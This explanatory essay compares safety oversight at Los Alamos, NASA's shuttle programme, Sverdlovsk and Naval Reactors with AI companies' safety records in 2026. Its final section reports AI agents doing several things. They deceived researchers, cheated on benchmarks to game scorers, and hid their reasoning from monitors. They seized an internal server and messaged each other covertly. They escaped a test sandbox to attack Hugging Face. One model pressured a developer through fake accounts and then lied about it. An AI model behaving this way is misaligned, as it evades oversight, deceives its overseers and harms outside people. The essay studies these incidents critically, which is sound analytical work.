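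McMillan was a nuclear physicist and weapons designer, so he understood chain reactions far better than most executives. He was also responsible for meeting production goals. Don Nichols, then NNSA's safety chief, said McMillan did not realize how serious the shortage of engineers was until NNSA "helped him take notice". McMillan's expertise did not make up for it, and someone outside the laboratory had to press him to act.

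McMillan told employees that the pause would last less than a year, but much of the work was still stopped four years later. Experts the laboratory had hired reported at the end of 2013 that its managers had not yet fully committed to criticality safety, and they traced nine weaknesses to a focus on production. According to GAO, external reviewers later found that about 300 of the plutonium building's roughly 400 criticality evaluations did not comply with the rules.

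The table shows how many criticality specialists Los Alamos had at different times. The counts come from different sources, which may define a specialist slightly differently.

| Date | Operator | Criticality specialists | Number needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006, two months after the takeover | Consortium, with staff inherited from the university | 10 | More than 30 |
| 2011 | Consortium | 14 | Not stated |
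| 2013 | Consortium | 1 | Not stated |
| Early 2017 | Consortium | 10 | 27 |
| 2021 | Triad, the current operator | Enough to meet the staffing targets | Not stated |

The university left its successor with less than a third of the specialists it needed, so production bonuses can't have created the shortage. The consortium first hired a few more, then lost nearly all of them, which is the best evidence that corporate management made things worse. Both operators also had trouble with routine discipline. In 2003, under the university, two workers inhaled plutonium after a chemical reaction involving a kind of cleaning cloth that the Energy Department had banned in 1994. In 2016, under the consortium, workers used the same kind of cloth to mop up a plutonium spill.

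The consortium had little to lose financially from any single failure. In 2015 NNSA threatened to fine it more than half a million dollars for its criticality problems, then decided not to. The next year NNSA paid it $10.7 million out of a possible $14.4 million in the fee category that included plutonium production. The government also reimbursed its expenses, so taxpayers paid most of the cost of the shutdown. The consortium eventually lost more when NNSA let its contract expire in 2018, eight years before the latest possible date.

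### What auditors found after 2018

The current operator, Triad, combines the University of California with Texas A&M University and Battelle, a research organization. Triad's pay depends more on performance than the consortium's did. According to GAO, the consortium could earn a fixed fee of 2% and up to another 0.5% for performance, while Triad can earn a fixed fee of 1% and up to another 1.275% for performance. If performance pay itself caused the consortium's failures, Triad's contract should be more dangerous. But NNSA also rates Triad partly on safety, and it added a clause requiring Triad to improve the laboratory's safety culture.

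GAO found signs of progress by 2022. Managers had reported incidents in which they were the main people involved, and Triad had nearly cleared its inherited backlog of faulty criticality evaluations. But workers had let water overflow in a plutonium vault by not following procedures, and NNSA officials said that some people in the plutonium building still put efficiency ahead of safety. Defense Daily's *Los Alamos Lab Contractor Cited For Series of Plutonium Facility Safety Violations* reports that Triad broke the department's safety requirements in at least four incidents there between February and July 2021.

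NNSA also thought some of Triad's new limits on plutonium were too strict, because frustrated workers might start ignoring them. An operator can quickly write a stricter rule to look cautious, but getting workers to follow it for years is much harder.

Inspectors from the Energy Department examined two of the building's safety systems in mid-2025 and found that staff generally operated and maintained them properly. But their report, *Independent Assessment of Safety System Management at Los Alamos National Laboratory* (2026), made four formal findings against Triad. In its earthquake analysis, Triad had assumed that only one room would catch fire, although its own calculations showed that several fires were possible, and it had not allowed for a partial failure of the ventilation. The inspectors thought that people outside could receive a larger dose of radiation than Triad had estimated.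 Outside inspectors found these errors in analysis, which are a kind that scientists and engineers ought to be good at catching.

### A safety board that cannot give orders

Members of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board found the surplus plutonium in 2007. Congress set up the board in 1988 to oversee the Energy Department's nuclear weapons sites, after the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl had weakened trust in nuclear safety. It is separate from the department, so it comes close to the independent oversight that biology laboratories mostly lack. It is meant to have five members, all experts in nuclear safety, whom the president nominates and the Senate confirms. About 110 staff support them, including inspectors stationed at Los Alamos.

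The board cannot stop work, fine anyone, or make the energy secretary accept its formal recommendations. But it publishes them, and the secretary must answer in writing, according to GAO's *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2025). The board also publishes its inspectors' regular reports, so the public and Congress can learn about problems that a laboratory would rather not disclose.

In 2006 the board concluded that Los Alamos needed to more than triple its criticality safety staff. Three people had died in accidental chain reactions at the site, but a senior official replied that the laboratory did not consider such an accident credible. Seven years later it had only one criticality safety engineer left. The board had been right about the danger but could not make anyone hire more staff, whereas NNSA, which paid the operator, got the plutonium work stopped with one telephone call.

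The board has since lost much of even this limited power. It needs three members for a quorum, and it dropped to two in January 2025. The acting chairman, Thomas Summers, left when his term ended on 18 October 2025 (DNFSB (2025)). Members may normally stay past the end of their terms only to preserve a quorum, which the board had already lost. His departure left one member, Patricia Lee, according to Shetty's *U.S. Weapons Complex Safety Board at Risk* (2025). Since January 2026, after a year without a quorum, the board has been able to offer only informal advice, which the secretary has no duty to answer. It still had a single member in August 2026, according to nuclear-news' *DOE Again Denies Access to Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2026), a post on a campaign site.

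Presidents of both parties have left seats empty, and the board has not had all five members since 2017. An overseer that depends on political appointments can lose its authority through vacancies, without anyone having to argue publicly for abolishing it.

The board's staff can still inspect sites and publish their findings, but they now have trouble getting information, even though the law requires the Energy Department to give them prompt and unfettered access. *Here's why a top safety watchdog can't get full access* (Neugeboren, 2026), an article about the nuclear site in Nevada, reports that the board's chair told Congress in the summer of 2026 that the board could not get unredacted reports from top officials, schedules of highly hazardous activities, or operational databases. According to the campaign site, the department has also restricted access at Los Alamos, which is increasing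 its production of plutonium weapon cores. Members of the board discovered the surplus plutonium in 2007 by entering the vaults and comparing their contents with the inventory, which they could not have done from a redacted report.

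## Organizations led by managers, officers and engineers

NASA managers, Soviet officers and American admirals have also controlled technology that could kill people. The failures at CDC, Los Alamos and UCLA should be judged against their records, which differ widely.

### The night before the Challenger launch

The space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart soon after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of its booster rockets. Rubber O-rings were supposed to seal each joint as the rocket ignited, but cold makes rubber stiff. Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, compared using a cold ring to trying to shove a brick, rather than a sponge, into a crack.

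The forecast for launch time was about 26°F (-3°C). No shuttle had flown with its O-rings colder than 53°F (12°C), and on that flight a lot of soot had blown past the first O-ring. Testimony published by the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident describes a conference call the evening before the launch, on which Thiokol's engineers recommended against launching below 53°F. George Hardy, an official at the NASA centre that managed the boosters, said he was "appalled" but would not launch against the company's advice. Lawrence Mulloy, NASA's booster manager, disputed the engineers' reading of the data. By his own account, he may also have said that such a limit might prevent NASA from launching until April.

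Thiokol asked to leave the call for five minutes and was gone for about thirty. Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson went through the evidence again until they saw that nobody was listening. Jerry Mason, a senior vice president, said they had to make a management decision. He told Robert Lund, the vice president for engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Lund had presented the recommendation against launching, but he and three other managers now reversed it. Boisjoly testified that no engineer outside management spoke in favour of the launch.

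The managers who overruled the engineers on the Challenger launch had technical backgrounds themselves, so the case is weaker evidence for leaving safety to technical people than it first appears. Lund understood the case against launching well enough to have presented it, and he knew just as much engineering when he changed his position half an hour later.

### Who had to prove what

Lund's explanation was that the burden of proof had changed. Thiokol had always had to convince NASA that its rockets were ready to fly. That evening, he testified, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready," and he could not prove it. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, pointed out that nobody could have. Five of the seals held on the day of the accident, so a proof that they would all fail in the cold would have been wrong.

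When data are scarce, the side that has to prove its case usually loses. Boisjoly admitted that he could not quantify the danger, and soot had also blown past a ring on a flight at 75°F, which made the link with temperature less clear. But the evidence that the seals would work was also weak. Mulloy cited two tests in which a ring had sealed at 30°F, but both used a test device instead of a real joint.

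Suppose losing the shuttle and its crew is 1,000 times as bad as a delay. Launching is then worthwhile only if the chance of a loss is below 1 in 1,000. If the evidence shows only that the chance is somewhere between 1 in 10 and 1 in 10,000, nobody can prove whether it is above or below that threshold. A company that requires proof of safety to launch will delay the launch, while one that requires proof of danger to delay will go ahead, even if both have the same engineers and data.

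The witnesses disagreed about how much NASA's pressure mattered. Boisjoly felt it had changed the outcome of the meeting, while Mason said it made little difference to him. The commission also blamed poor communication. Late that night Mulloy called Arnold Aldrich, who managed the shuttle programme, and warned him that rough seas might prevent ships from recovering the boosters. He did not mention the argument about the seals, which he considered settled at his own level. The commission thought the officials who approved the launch would very probably have stopped it if they had known all the facts.

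### Vaughan's explanation

According to *Power to Explore*, a history of the NASA centre involved, the commission concluded that managers at Thiokol and NASA had known, or should have known, that the joints were hazardous. Many people took this to mean that the managers had knowingly put the schedule ahead of the crew. In *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations* (1998), the sociologist Diane Vaughan calls this type of explanation "amoral calculation", in which people weigh costs and benefits, and self-interest, money or politics leads them to do wrong deliberately.

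Vaughan later rejected that explanation for *Challenger*. She told Times Higher Education that the actions she had first thought were violations in fact followed NASA's rules. Her 1996 book, *The Challenger Launch Decision*, describes a mistake that built up over years. When an O-ring came back damaged, engineers worked out why and made a repair, such as adding heat-resistant putty. The next shuttle returned safely, so the damage began to look like an acceptable risk. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* credits her with popularizing the term "normalization of deviance" for this process.

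Boisjoly's own testimony supports her. He objected to launching in colder weather than ever before, but one of the charts he presented that night explained why he had been comfortable flying with damaged rings in normal conditions. Mulloy had put a formal constraint on launches after a seal failed in 1985, then waived it for six flights in a row.

The shuttle had flown successfully 24 times, but this was much weaker evidence of safety than it seemed. Even if the boosters destroyed the shuttle on one launch in ten, 24 successes in a row would happen about 8% of the time.

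Other evidence fits her account less well. The commission found that NASA had rejected its own engineers' early judgement that the joint's design was unacceptable, and had played down the problem in briefings as it got worse. The philosopher Robert Allinson also objected to her conclusion, complaining in *The "Cog in the Machine" Manifesto* that she made the disaster look inevitable and its managers look like parts of a machine.

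Vaughan explains the years of flying with damaged seals better than she explains the last night, when the engineers opposed the launch. Her account also weakens the case for scientific leadership. Putting engineers in charge might have solved the problem if managers had simply ignored them, but if the engineers also got used to the damage, a technical leader could have too.

### The loss of Columbia

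In 2003 the shuttle *Columbia* broke up on its way back to Earth, killing another seven astronauts. A piece of insulating foam had hit its wing during launch. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) found that foam had been striking shuttles for 22 years and that managers had come to treat it as a maintenance issue.

Engineers asked for pictures of the wing while *Columbia* was in orbit, and managers refused. The engineers then had to show that the shuttle was in danger without the pictures that might have shown it. The board wrote that "NASA inverted this burden of proof." The engineers also made a mistake by estimating the damage with a computer model designed for much smaller debris. The foam was about 400 times larger than the debris the model was meant to handle.

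NASA had listed 4,222 hazards that could destroy a shuttle and its crew, and it had granted waivers for about three-quarters of them. More than a third of those waivers had gone unreviewed for ten years.

After *Challenger*, NASA set up a new safety office at its headquarters, as the earlier commission recommended. But safety staff elsewhere in the agency still got most of their funding from the programmes they were supposed to check. The board found that these staff said very little while *Columbia* was in orbit.

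The board's general explanation was close to Vaughan's, but it does not independently support her theory, because she wrote most of one chapter of the board's report, according to *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006). The findings about waivers and funding do not depend on her theory.

### The anthrax release at Sverdlovsk

In April 1979 people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk began dying of anthrax that had escaped from a military plant producing it for weapons. Someone had removed a clogged filter from an exhaust vent, nobody replaced it, and the machinery ran for several hours, according to *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks*. *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016* attributes the error to miscommunication.

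Soviet reports listed 96 cases and 66 deaths, while witnesses put the deaths at about 105. *Syndromic Surveillance for Influenzalike Illness in Ambulatory Care Setting* reports 77 confirmed cases of inhaled anthrax and 68 deaths in 43 days. The true number is unknown, partly because the KGB, the Soviet security service, reportedly destroyed most of the hospital records.

Officials said the victims had eaten contaminated meat. People who believed this had reason to avoid meat but no reason to think the air had been dangerous. Soviet and foreign scientists later traced the outbreak to the plant. Most victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of it, which is hard to explain if the cause was meat. Autopsy tissue also survived, and *A Bacillus anthracis Genome Sequence from the Sverdlovsk 1979 Autopsy Specimens* reports the bacterium's DNA sequence.

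Military command is a poor explanation for the lie. An international treaty had banned all work on biological weapons since 1975, so telling the truth would have meant admitting to an illegal programme, and a civilian director of the plant would have had the same reason to lie. The US Army's anthrax shipments were also a serious mistake, but the work was legal and the Department of Defense disclosed the error.

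The failure to pass on a message about the missing filter, by contrast, could have happened under an officer, a factory manager or a professor. Secrecy may have made the failure more likely by keeping out outside inspectors, but no evidence shows that an inspector would have caught it. Sverdlovsk is the only well-documented accident in a biological weapons programme since 1975, though there were almost certainly others. Nobody can say how often such programmes have accidents, because the governments that run them hide the records.

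### The Navy's reactors

The US Navy's nuclear propulsion programme, Naval Reactors, is also military, and most of its technical requirements are classified. Yet it publishes yearly safety reports and has one of the best safety records of any organization that handles dangerous technology.

Admiral Hyman Rickover founded the naval nuclear propulsion programme in 1948 and ran it for 34 years. In 1982 President Reagan signed an order setting rules for choosing later directors (Reagan Library, 1982). A director must have a technical background and experience in naval nuclear propulsion. The term is normally eight years, so a director is likely to still be in charge when a bad shortcut causes trouble. The director also has direct access to the secretary of energy under *50 USC 2406*.

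NASA (2003) studied the programme in the months around the *Columbia* accident. About 300 of the 380 people at headquarters were engineers, and every manager had technical training, including the head of public communications. The director interviewed every engineer who applied to work there. Heads of field offices and contractors discussed problems privately with the director at least every two weeks. If nobody disagreed with a proposal, managers were supposed to look for objections themselves.

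Before a new reactor went to sea, representatives of the shipyard, the crew, the laboratory that designed the reactor and the programme's local office all had to approve the test procedures. Anyone these groups assigned to monitor the work could halt it if it looked unsafe. Only the director could authorize the reactor's first chain reaction. The main contractors received a fixed fee with no bonuses, unlike the companies that later ran Los Alamos.

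By 2003 the programme had run reactors for a combined total of about 5,400 years without a reactor accident. If accidents happened once every 1,800 reactor-years on average, there would be only about a 5% chance of such a record, so the true rate is probably lower. For the 103 reactors the Navy had at the time, one accident every 1,800 reactor-years would mean one roughly every 17 years.

The programme's injury record is good too. *Occupational Safety, Health, and Occupational Medicine Report* (Mueller, Gang and Petit, 2026) gives a rate of 0.73 injuries and illnesses per 100 full-time workers at its laboratories and training sites in 2025, compared with 2.6 across American industry in 2024. But these are the programme's own figures, and at Los Alamos a low injury rate coexisted with poor control of nuclear hazards. The programme has also caused environmental damage, and GAO reports that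 Naval Reactors has to clean up contamination at four sites.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to NASA. The Navy designs its reactors with wide safety margins so operators have time to respond when something fails, while a failure during a shuttle launch can kill the crew within seconds. The Navy has also had far more operating time to find and correct mistakes.

### Whether Naval Reactors is independent

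The Columbia board admired the Naval Reactors programme for separating technical authority from the managers responsible for cost and schedule. But NASA's study, which a Naval Reactors official helped check, described less separation. The director was responsible for both delivering the reactors and keeping them safe, and the project officers and technical chiefs all reported to him. NASA thought this arrangement was more like its own shuttle programme than like SUBSAFE, the Navy's programme for preventing submarines from flooding.

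Both descriptions are partly right. The fleet operates the ships, and Naval Reactors sets the limits for running their reactors. A captain in a hurry can't relax those limits. But within Naval Reactors, the same admiral is responsible for both safety and getting reactors built. The only outside safety review of the ships' reactors came from the civilian nuclear regulator and its advisory committee, which examined aspects of new designs. By the standard GAO applied to the biology agencies, Naval Reactors mostly regulates itself.

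SUBSAFE is a clearer example of separation. The Navy created it two months after the submarine *Thresher* sank in 1963. A technical authority decides which options are acceptable, and the managers responsible for cost and schedule can choose only from those. A separate group checks that they comply.

### What the Columbia board recommended

The board wanted NASA to adopt much the same arrangement. It recommended an independent technical authority that would set the shuttle's engineering requirements, decide what counted as an anomaly, and verify that each shuttle was ready to launch. Only this authority could grant waivers. NASA's headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. "The programme should not be deciding its own margins," board member Stephen Turcotte said, as quoted by Warwick.

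The board also cited the Aerospace Corporation, a research organization that checks rockets for the US Air Force and faces no cost or schedule pressure. The launches it checked had a failure rate of 2.9%, compared with 14.6% for commercial launches. The checks may well have prevented failures, but the two sets of launches probably had different rockets and budgets, so the whole gap can't be attributed to the checks.

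NASA created independent engineering capacity before flights resumed in July 2005, according to BTW Media. A review group judged that the agency had met the intent of 12 of the board's 15 recommendations for returning to flight. But an independent authority's power to reject a hazard does not ensure that engineers can remove it. The first shuttle to fly shed another large piece of foam, and NASA stopped flights again to change the design.

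### Hospitals led by physicians

Accident investigations cover one organization at a time, but in 2011 Amanda Goodall, who studies leadership, compared the 100 top-ranked US hospitals in each of three specialties (cancer, digestive disorders and heart care). Those whose chief executive was a physician had quality scores about 25% higher than the others.

The study supports the idea that leaders should understand the work, but it does not show that physician leaders made the hospitals better. Excellent hospitals may find it easier to attract distinguished doctors as chief executives, or may prefer to appoint them.

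That alone could produce a gap of the same size. In a hypothetical group of 100 hospitals, 50 are excellent and score 90, and 50 are ordinary and score 50. The chief executive has no effect on the score, but excellent hospitals appoint a physician to the job 60% of the time, and ordinary ones 20% of the time. The 40 hospitals led by physicians would then average 80, which is 26% higher than the average of about 63 at the other 60.

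A better study would follow hospitals that replaced a manager with a physician, or the reverse, and check whether quality changed afterwards. Even that would show only whether physician leaders improve care, which is a hospital's main job. It would not show whether they are more willing to delay the main job for safety, as the safest decision at Thiokol would have required.

### Knowledge and independence

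The table compares the aerospace and naval cases by what the decision-makers knew and whether they were responsible for the schedule. It leaves out Sverdlovsk because too little is known about who made the decisions there.

| Organization | Technical knowledge | Responsible for the schedule | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morton Thiokol, 1986 | High | Yes | Reversed its engineers' advice, and *Challenger* was lost |
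| Shuttle programme, 2003 | High | Yes | Refused to get pictures, and *Columbia* was lost |
| Naval Reactors | High | Yes for building reactors, no for operating ships | No reactor accidents by 2003 |
| SUBSAFE | High | No | Largely met its aim of avoiding accidents, in the Columbia board's view |
| Aerospace Corporation | High | No | Fewer launch failures than in the commercial sector |

All five organizations had plenty of technical knowledge, so it can't explain the differences between them. Independence from the schedule is a better explanation, although Naval Reactors was only partly independent and still did very well. Its director's long tenure, the contractors' fixed fees and the habit of seeking out disagreement may have had some of the same effects, by making hurrying less rewarding and objecting easier.

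None of the five had an independent authority that lacked technical knowledge, so they cannot show that independence alone would be enough, and it probably would not be. SUBSAFE's technical authority has to know which options are acceptable, and an official who could not understand Boisjoly's charts would have had to take either his word or Mulloy's.

These cases also count against the premise that organizations not led by scientists do worse. The best long-term record belongs to a programme run by engineers under an admiral. Under its rules, the director must know about naval reactors but need not have worked as a research scientist. However, Sverdlovsk and the shuttle accidents killed far more people than any accident at CDC or Los Alamos described earlier.

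## The record of AI companies led by scientists and by others

When Amodei contrasted scientists with social-media entrepreneurs in January 2026, he named two scientists who ran leading AI companies, himself and Demis Hassabis. Seven months later, Hassabis stepped down as CEO of Google DeepMind to become its chairman and the chief scientist of its parent company, Alphabet (Nolan, 2026, *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*).

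### Who runs the companies

Koray Kavukcuoglu, who took over the daily running of Google DeepMind, is also a scientist. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *Turkish engineer named to lead Google DeepMind*, he spent 13 years there and set up its deep learning team. But he is a senior vice president, not a chief executive, and reports to Sundar Pichai, who runs Google and Alphabet. Hassabis also had a corporate boss after Google bought DeepMind in 2014.

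The table shows who leads five of the best-known AI developers and who could overrule them.

| Company | Leader | Training | Who could overrule the leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Dario Amodei | Doctorate in physics, on networks of neurons | The board |
| Google DeepMind | Koray Kavukcuoglu | Doctorate in computer science | Pichai, who trained in engineering and business |
| OpenAI | Sam Altman | Left university without a degree | The board |
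| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg | Left university without a degree | In practice nobody, because he controls most shareholder votes |
| SpaceXAI, formerly xAI | Elon Musk | Undergraduate study of physics and economics | In practice nobody, because he controls the company |

Only Anthropic clearly has a research scientist in overall charge, but it has now sold shares to the public (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*). Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, left in August to co-found a smaller company. He told the *New York Times* that working outside a public company gives his team room to make decisions that are not purely in its financial interest. If he is right, Anthropic's public listing may affect its caution more than its chief executive's doctorate does.

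OpenAI is hard to classify as scientist-led or not. Altman made his career investing in start-ups, but scientists do the research, and in 2026 the company's chief scientist proposed industry-wide limits on AI development. Altman called the proposal the most important thing OpenAI had published in a while.

Senior researchers also move between these companies. Nolan reports that Noam Shazeer, who co-led Google's Gemini models, left for OpenAI, and that the Nobel laureate John Jumper went to Anthropic. If researchers bring a tradition of responsibility with them, all the large companies have some of it, whether or not their chief executives trained as scientists.

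### The model OpenAI did not release

One of the clearest acts of restraint in 2026 came from OpenAI, whose chief executive is not a scientist. On 28 September the company confirmed that it would not release a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. The model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026). In internal tests it had failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers, and done things outside its assigned tasks, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report summarized in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026).

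OpenAI made a real sacrifice, since it had planned to launch the model in October and expected it to be much better at working without human help. But it had released GPT-6 Astra earlier in September and two related models the week before, so customers still had something new to buy. A successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, followed by mid-November. The decision probably cost OpenAI several weeks of sales of a better model, whereas the influenza researchers who paused in 2012 gave up a year of work.

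On the day OpenAI confirmed its decision, the AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests AI models, published findings about GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI was already selling. *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that the model attempted unauthorized cyberattacks more often than two earlier OpenAI models did. The institute had run the tests before the release. It used only simulations and switched off the safeguards that normally block such behaviour, so the result does not show that customers were in danger.

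OpenAI could reasonably have released one model and shelved the other. It had tested both, and safeguards may have been enough for the first but not for the second. Outsiders cannot check this, because OpenAI set the standard, ran the internal tests and decided whether the model had passed. A company could also publicize its decision to withhold a model that wasn't ready to sell in order to look careful, although nothing suggests that OpenAI did so.

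### Other delays, and who chose them

Anthropic's best example is less public. Its spokesperson told Mills that the company had delayed pretraining, the first long stage of training, for a recent model to improve security. This is potentially a stronger precaution than OpenAI's, because nobody can steal or lose control of a model that does not exist yet. But the spokesperson was responding to a critical article, and the delay's significance is hard to judge without knowing how long it lasted or what a rival gained from it.

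Some of the companies' restraint came at the US government's request. According to *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026), OpenAI at first offered GPT-5.6 only to "trusted partners" because the government had asked for time to assess what it could do. The government had earlier asked Anthropic to restrict access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because of their ability to carry out cyberattacks. The companies' compliance is little evidence of their own caution, just as the virologist Kawaoka's compliance during the 2014 funding pause was little evidence of his.

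A model can also be late for ordinary reasons. In August, Google's Gemini 3.5 Pro was months behind its June target, and the company had been losing senior researchers. Nobody called that delay responsible, but it is hard to tell from outside whether a company is struggling to finish a model or taking care over it.

### What the companies promise

A promise to pause could solve part of this problem, because outsiders could compare it with what the company later did. But these promises seem to be getting weaker. *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (Here & Now, 2026) describes an outside review that found the leading companies had quietly backed away from some of their safety protocols. Krishan (2026), in *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike*, reports that the companies had also reversed bans on military use and changed their "red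 lines", the things they had said they would never do.

Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills in November that "we may slow down or hold back even when it costs us." OpenAI's said that new safety requirements could slow its releases. "May" and "could" are honest if a company doesn't know what its next model will do, but nothing the companies did would break either statement. Berg's committee named the experiments it wanted everyone to defer in 1974, so anyone could tell what would break the pause. To make a comparable promise, an AI company would have to name the test result that requires a pause and the person who decides whether it has occurred.

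There is a reasonable case for vaguer wording. Companies wrote their early commitments before they knew which dangers would appear or how to measure them, and a rule that forces a pause over a harmless result will not last long. The biologists also changed their rules, but they did so when evidence accumulated that the danger was small, whereas most of the evidence at the AI companies in 2026 suggested that it was not.

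### How often the models cheat

There are now some outside measurements of safe practice. On 1 December 2026, Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models for safety, launched a public tracker with a benchmark for cheating by agents, meaning AI systems that carry out tasks on their own. An agent cheats if it gets a good score without properly doing the job. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives the example of an agent that had to free up space in storage shared by several teams and deleted a large file that another team was still using.

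Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives scores for 20 models on this test. Each score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The table shows nine of the scores, four from the tracker's front page and five from Faisal.

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
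| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Google's models provide the table's best test of Amodei's claim. Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated almost eight times as often as Gemini 4 Neon, a gap of 55 percentage points, which is larger than the gap between OpenAI's best model and Grok 4.7. Google's leadership cannot explain the difference, because the same organization made both models and the leadership change in August only replaced one researcher with another. The cheating rate of Anthropic's Claude Opus fell from 14.1% to 4.1% between two versions under the same chief executive. Training methods, model size or the effort spent on a particular release must matter a great deal, and any effect of the leader's background would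 be hard to separate from theirs.

The order of the top three companies is also uncertain. Faisal gives a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5. OpenAI's best score is just below that range and Google's best is just above it, and both scores also have margins of error. If Gray Swan repeated the test with 25 new scenarios, the three companies could plausibly rank in a different order, but Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash could not plausibly catch up by chance.

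Averages over scenarios can also hide what kind of problem a model has. A model that cheated in every run of one scenario and never in the other 24 would score 4%, and so would a model that cheated in one out of 25 runs of every scenario. A customer could avoid the first problem once somebody had found it, but the second might turn up in any task.

A low score might also mean that a model hides its cheating well. The AI Security Institute has used an automated monitor to look for cheating in models' reasoning and actions, and it treats its figures as lower bounds because the monitor may miss cases. Researchers told Mills that the most advanced internal models sometimes conceal their reasoning or give a misleading account of it. If models get better at this as their general ability grows, the strongest ones will look somewhat better than they are.

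Gray Swan has potential conflicts of interest. It funds its own public tests under a written conflict-of-interest policy, but it sells private tests to AI developers. Its co-founder Zico Kolter joined OpenAI's board in 2024, and OpenAI ranked first in the test. These ties are a good reason for someone else to repeat the test, though they are not evidence of bias.

Companies rank differently on other tests. One measures how well agents resist instructions that an attacker has hidden in a document or web page. Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon did best, with attack success rates of 2.3% and 2.5%, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch article. Anthropic's models were close behind. A company whose models are among the best at resisting outside manipulation can therefore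 also sell the model that cheats most.

### The summer's incidents

Benchmarks test the models, but safe practice also depends on how staff handle them. On 26 June 2026 an agent took control of a server inside OpenAI, and staff stepped in only about a week later, after the agents' activity had crashed it. According to Understanding AI's *Labs are struggling to keep frontier models under control*, staff then wiped the server, repaired the weaknesses the agents had used, and resumed training. But OpenAI officials say they had not noticed that the agents were using the server to pass messages to one another, so they did nothing to prevent it. Within days agents had taken over the server again and gone further into the company's network than before.

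CDC made a similar mistake before 2014 by correcting individual errors with anthrax without addressing the pattern. The mistake by OpenAI's staff is harder to excuse because they could have read the messages, but easier to excuse because few people had ever seen agents behave like this.

In July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages while looking for ways to fool the test's automatic scorer. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI confirmed its involvement on 21 July.

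Five days is quick compared with the biology laboratories. The CDC's director did not learn of the H5N1 contamination at his own laboratory for about six weeks, and the public learned of it later still. But Hugging Face had already announced the attack, so OpenAI could hardly have kept quiet for long, and its disclosure is weak evidence of candour.

OpenAI's later conduct is better evidence. It let three outside researchers work at its offices for a total of six days to study the agents' behaviour. Two came from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and the third from Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control. In METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (26 August 2026), they state that OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions except where noted. UCSF's scientists did nothing like this in 1977.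 Still, OpenAI chose to invite the investigators and could remove material from their account, whereas an accident investigator with legal powers would not have needed an invitation.

By early August Anthropic had also disclosed that its models had broken into outside organizations, according to Semafor. The AI Security Institute separately reported that both companies' models had taken unauthorized actions directed at real people during safety testing. An Anthropic model used fake accounts to pressure a human software developer, then lied about it. The tests measured the models' ability to attack computer systems, so some hostile behaviour was to be expected, but nobody had asked the models to involve strangers.

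Judging which company was more candid would require measuring its delays from the day its staff first knew of an incident. The delay in warning the affected organization should count separately from the delay in telling the public, because only the first exposes the victim to more harm. The July dates are not enough because they begin with the victim's announcement.

Meta also had an incident. In its September report on GPT-6 Astra, the AI Security Institute cites OpenAI's and Anthropic's own accounts of what their models did, but for Meta it cites a Reuters article about a report in The Information. This counts slightly in favour of OpenAI and Anthropic. But a company that kept a similar incident secret would appear to have a better record than all three.

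### An outside rating puts Anthropic first

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that has campaigned for a pause in advanced AI development, rates AI companies' safety practices twice a year. Krishan reports that seven experts graded nine companies in six areas for the summer 2026 index, and that Anthropic came first in five. This is the best published evidence for the weak version of Amodei's claim. The experts do not work for the companies, and Anthropic's newest models also rank near the top under Gray Swan's quite different method.

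AFP's *Global AI industry falls short on safety, think tank warns* (2026) reports that Anthropic had the highest score but that the industry as a whole fails to deal with "existential" threats. A ranking can support the claim that scientists are somewhat more careful than others, but showing that they are careful enough would require an absolute standard.

The five first places are also weaker evidence than five independent results would be. The areas include transparency, safety frameworks and governance, and a company that publishes a lot will tend to do well in all three because outside experts have to rely heavily on what it has written. A safety framework, like a biosafety level, also does not show how well people follow it.

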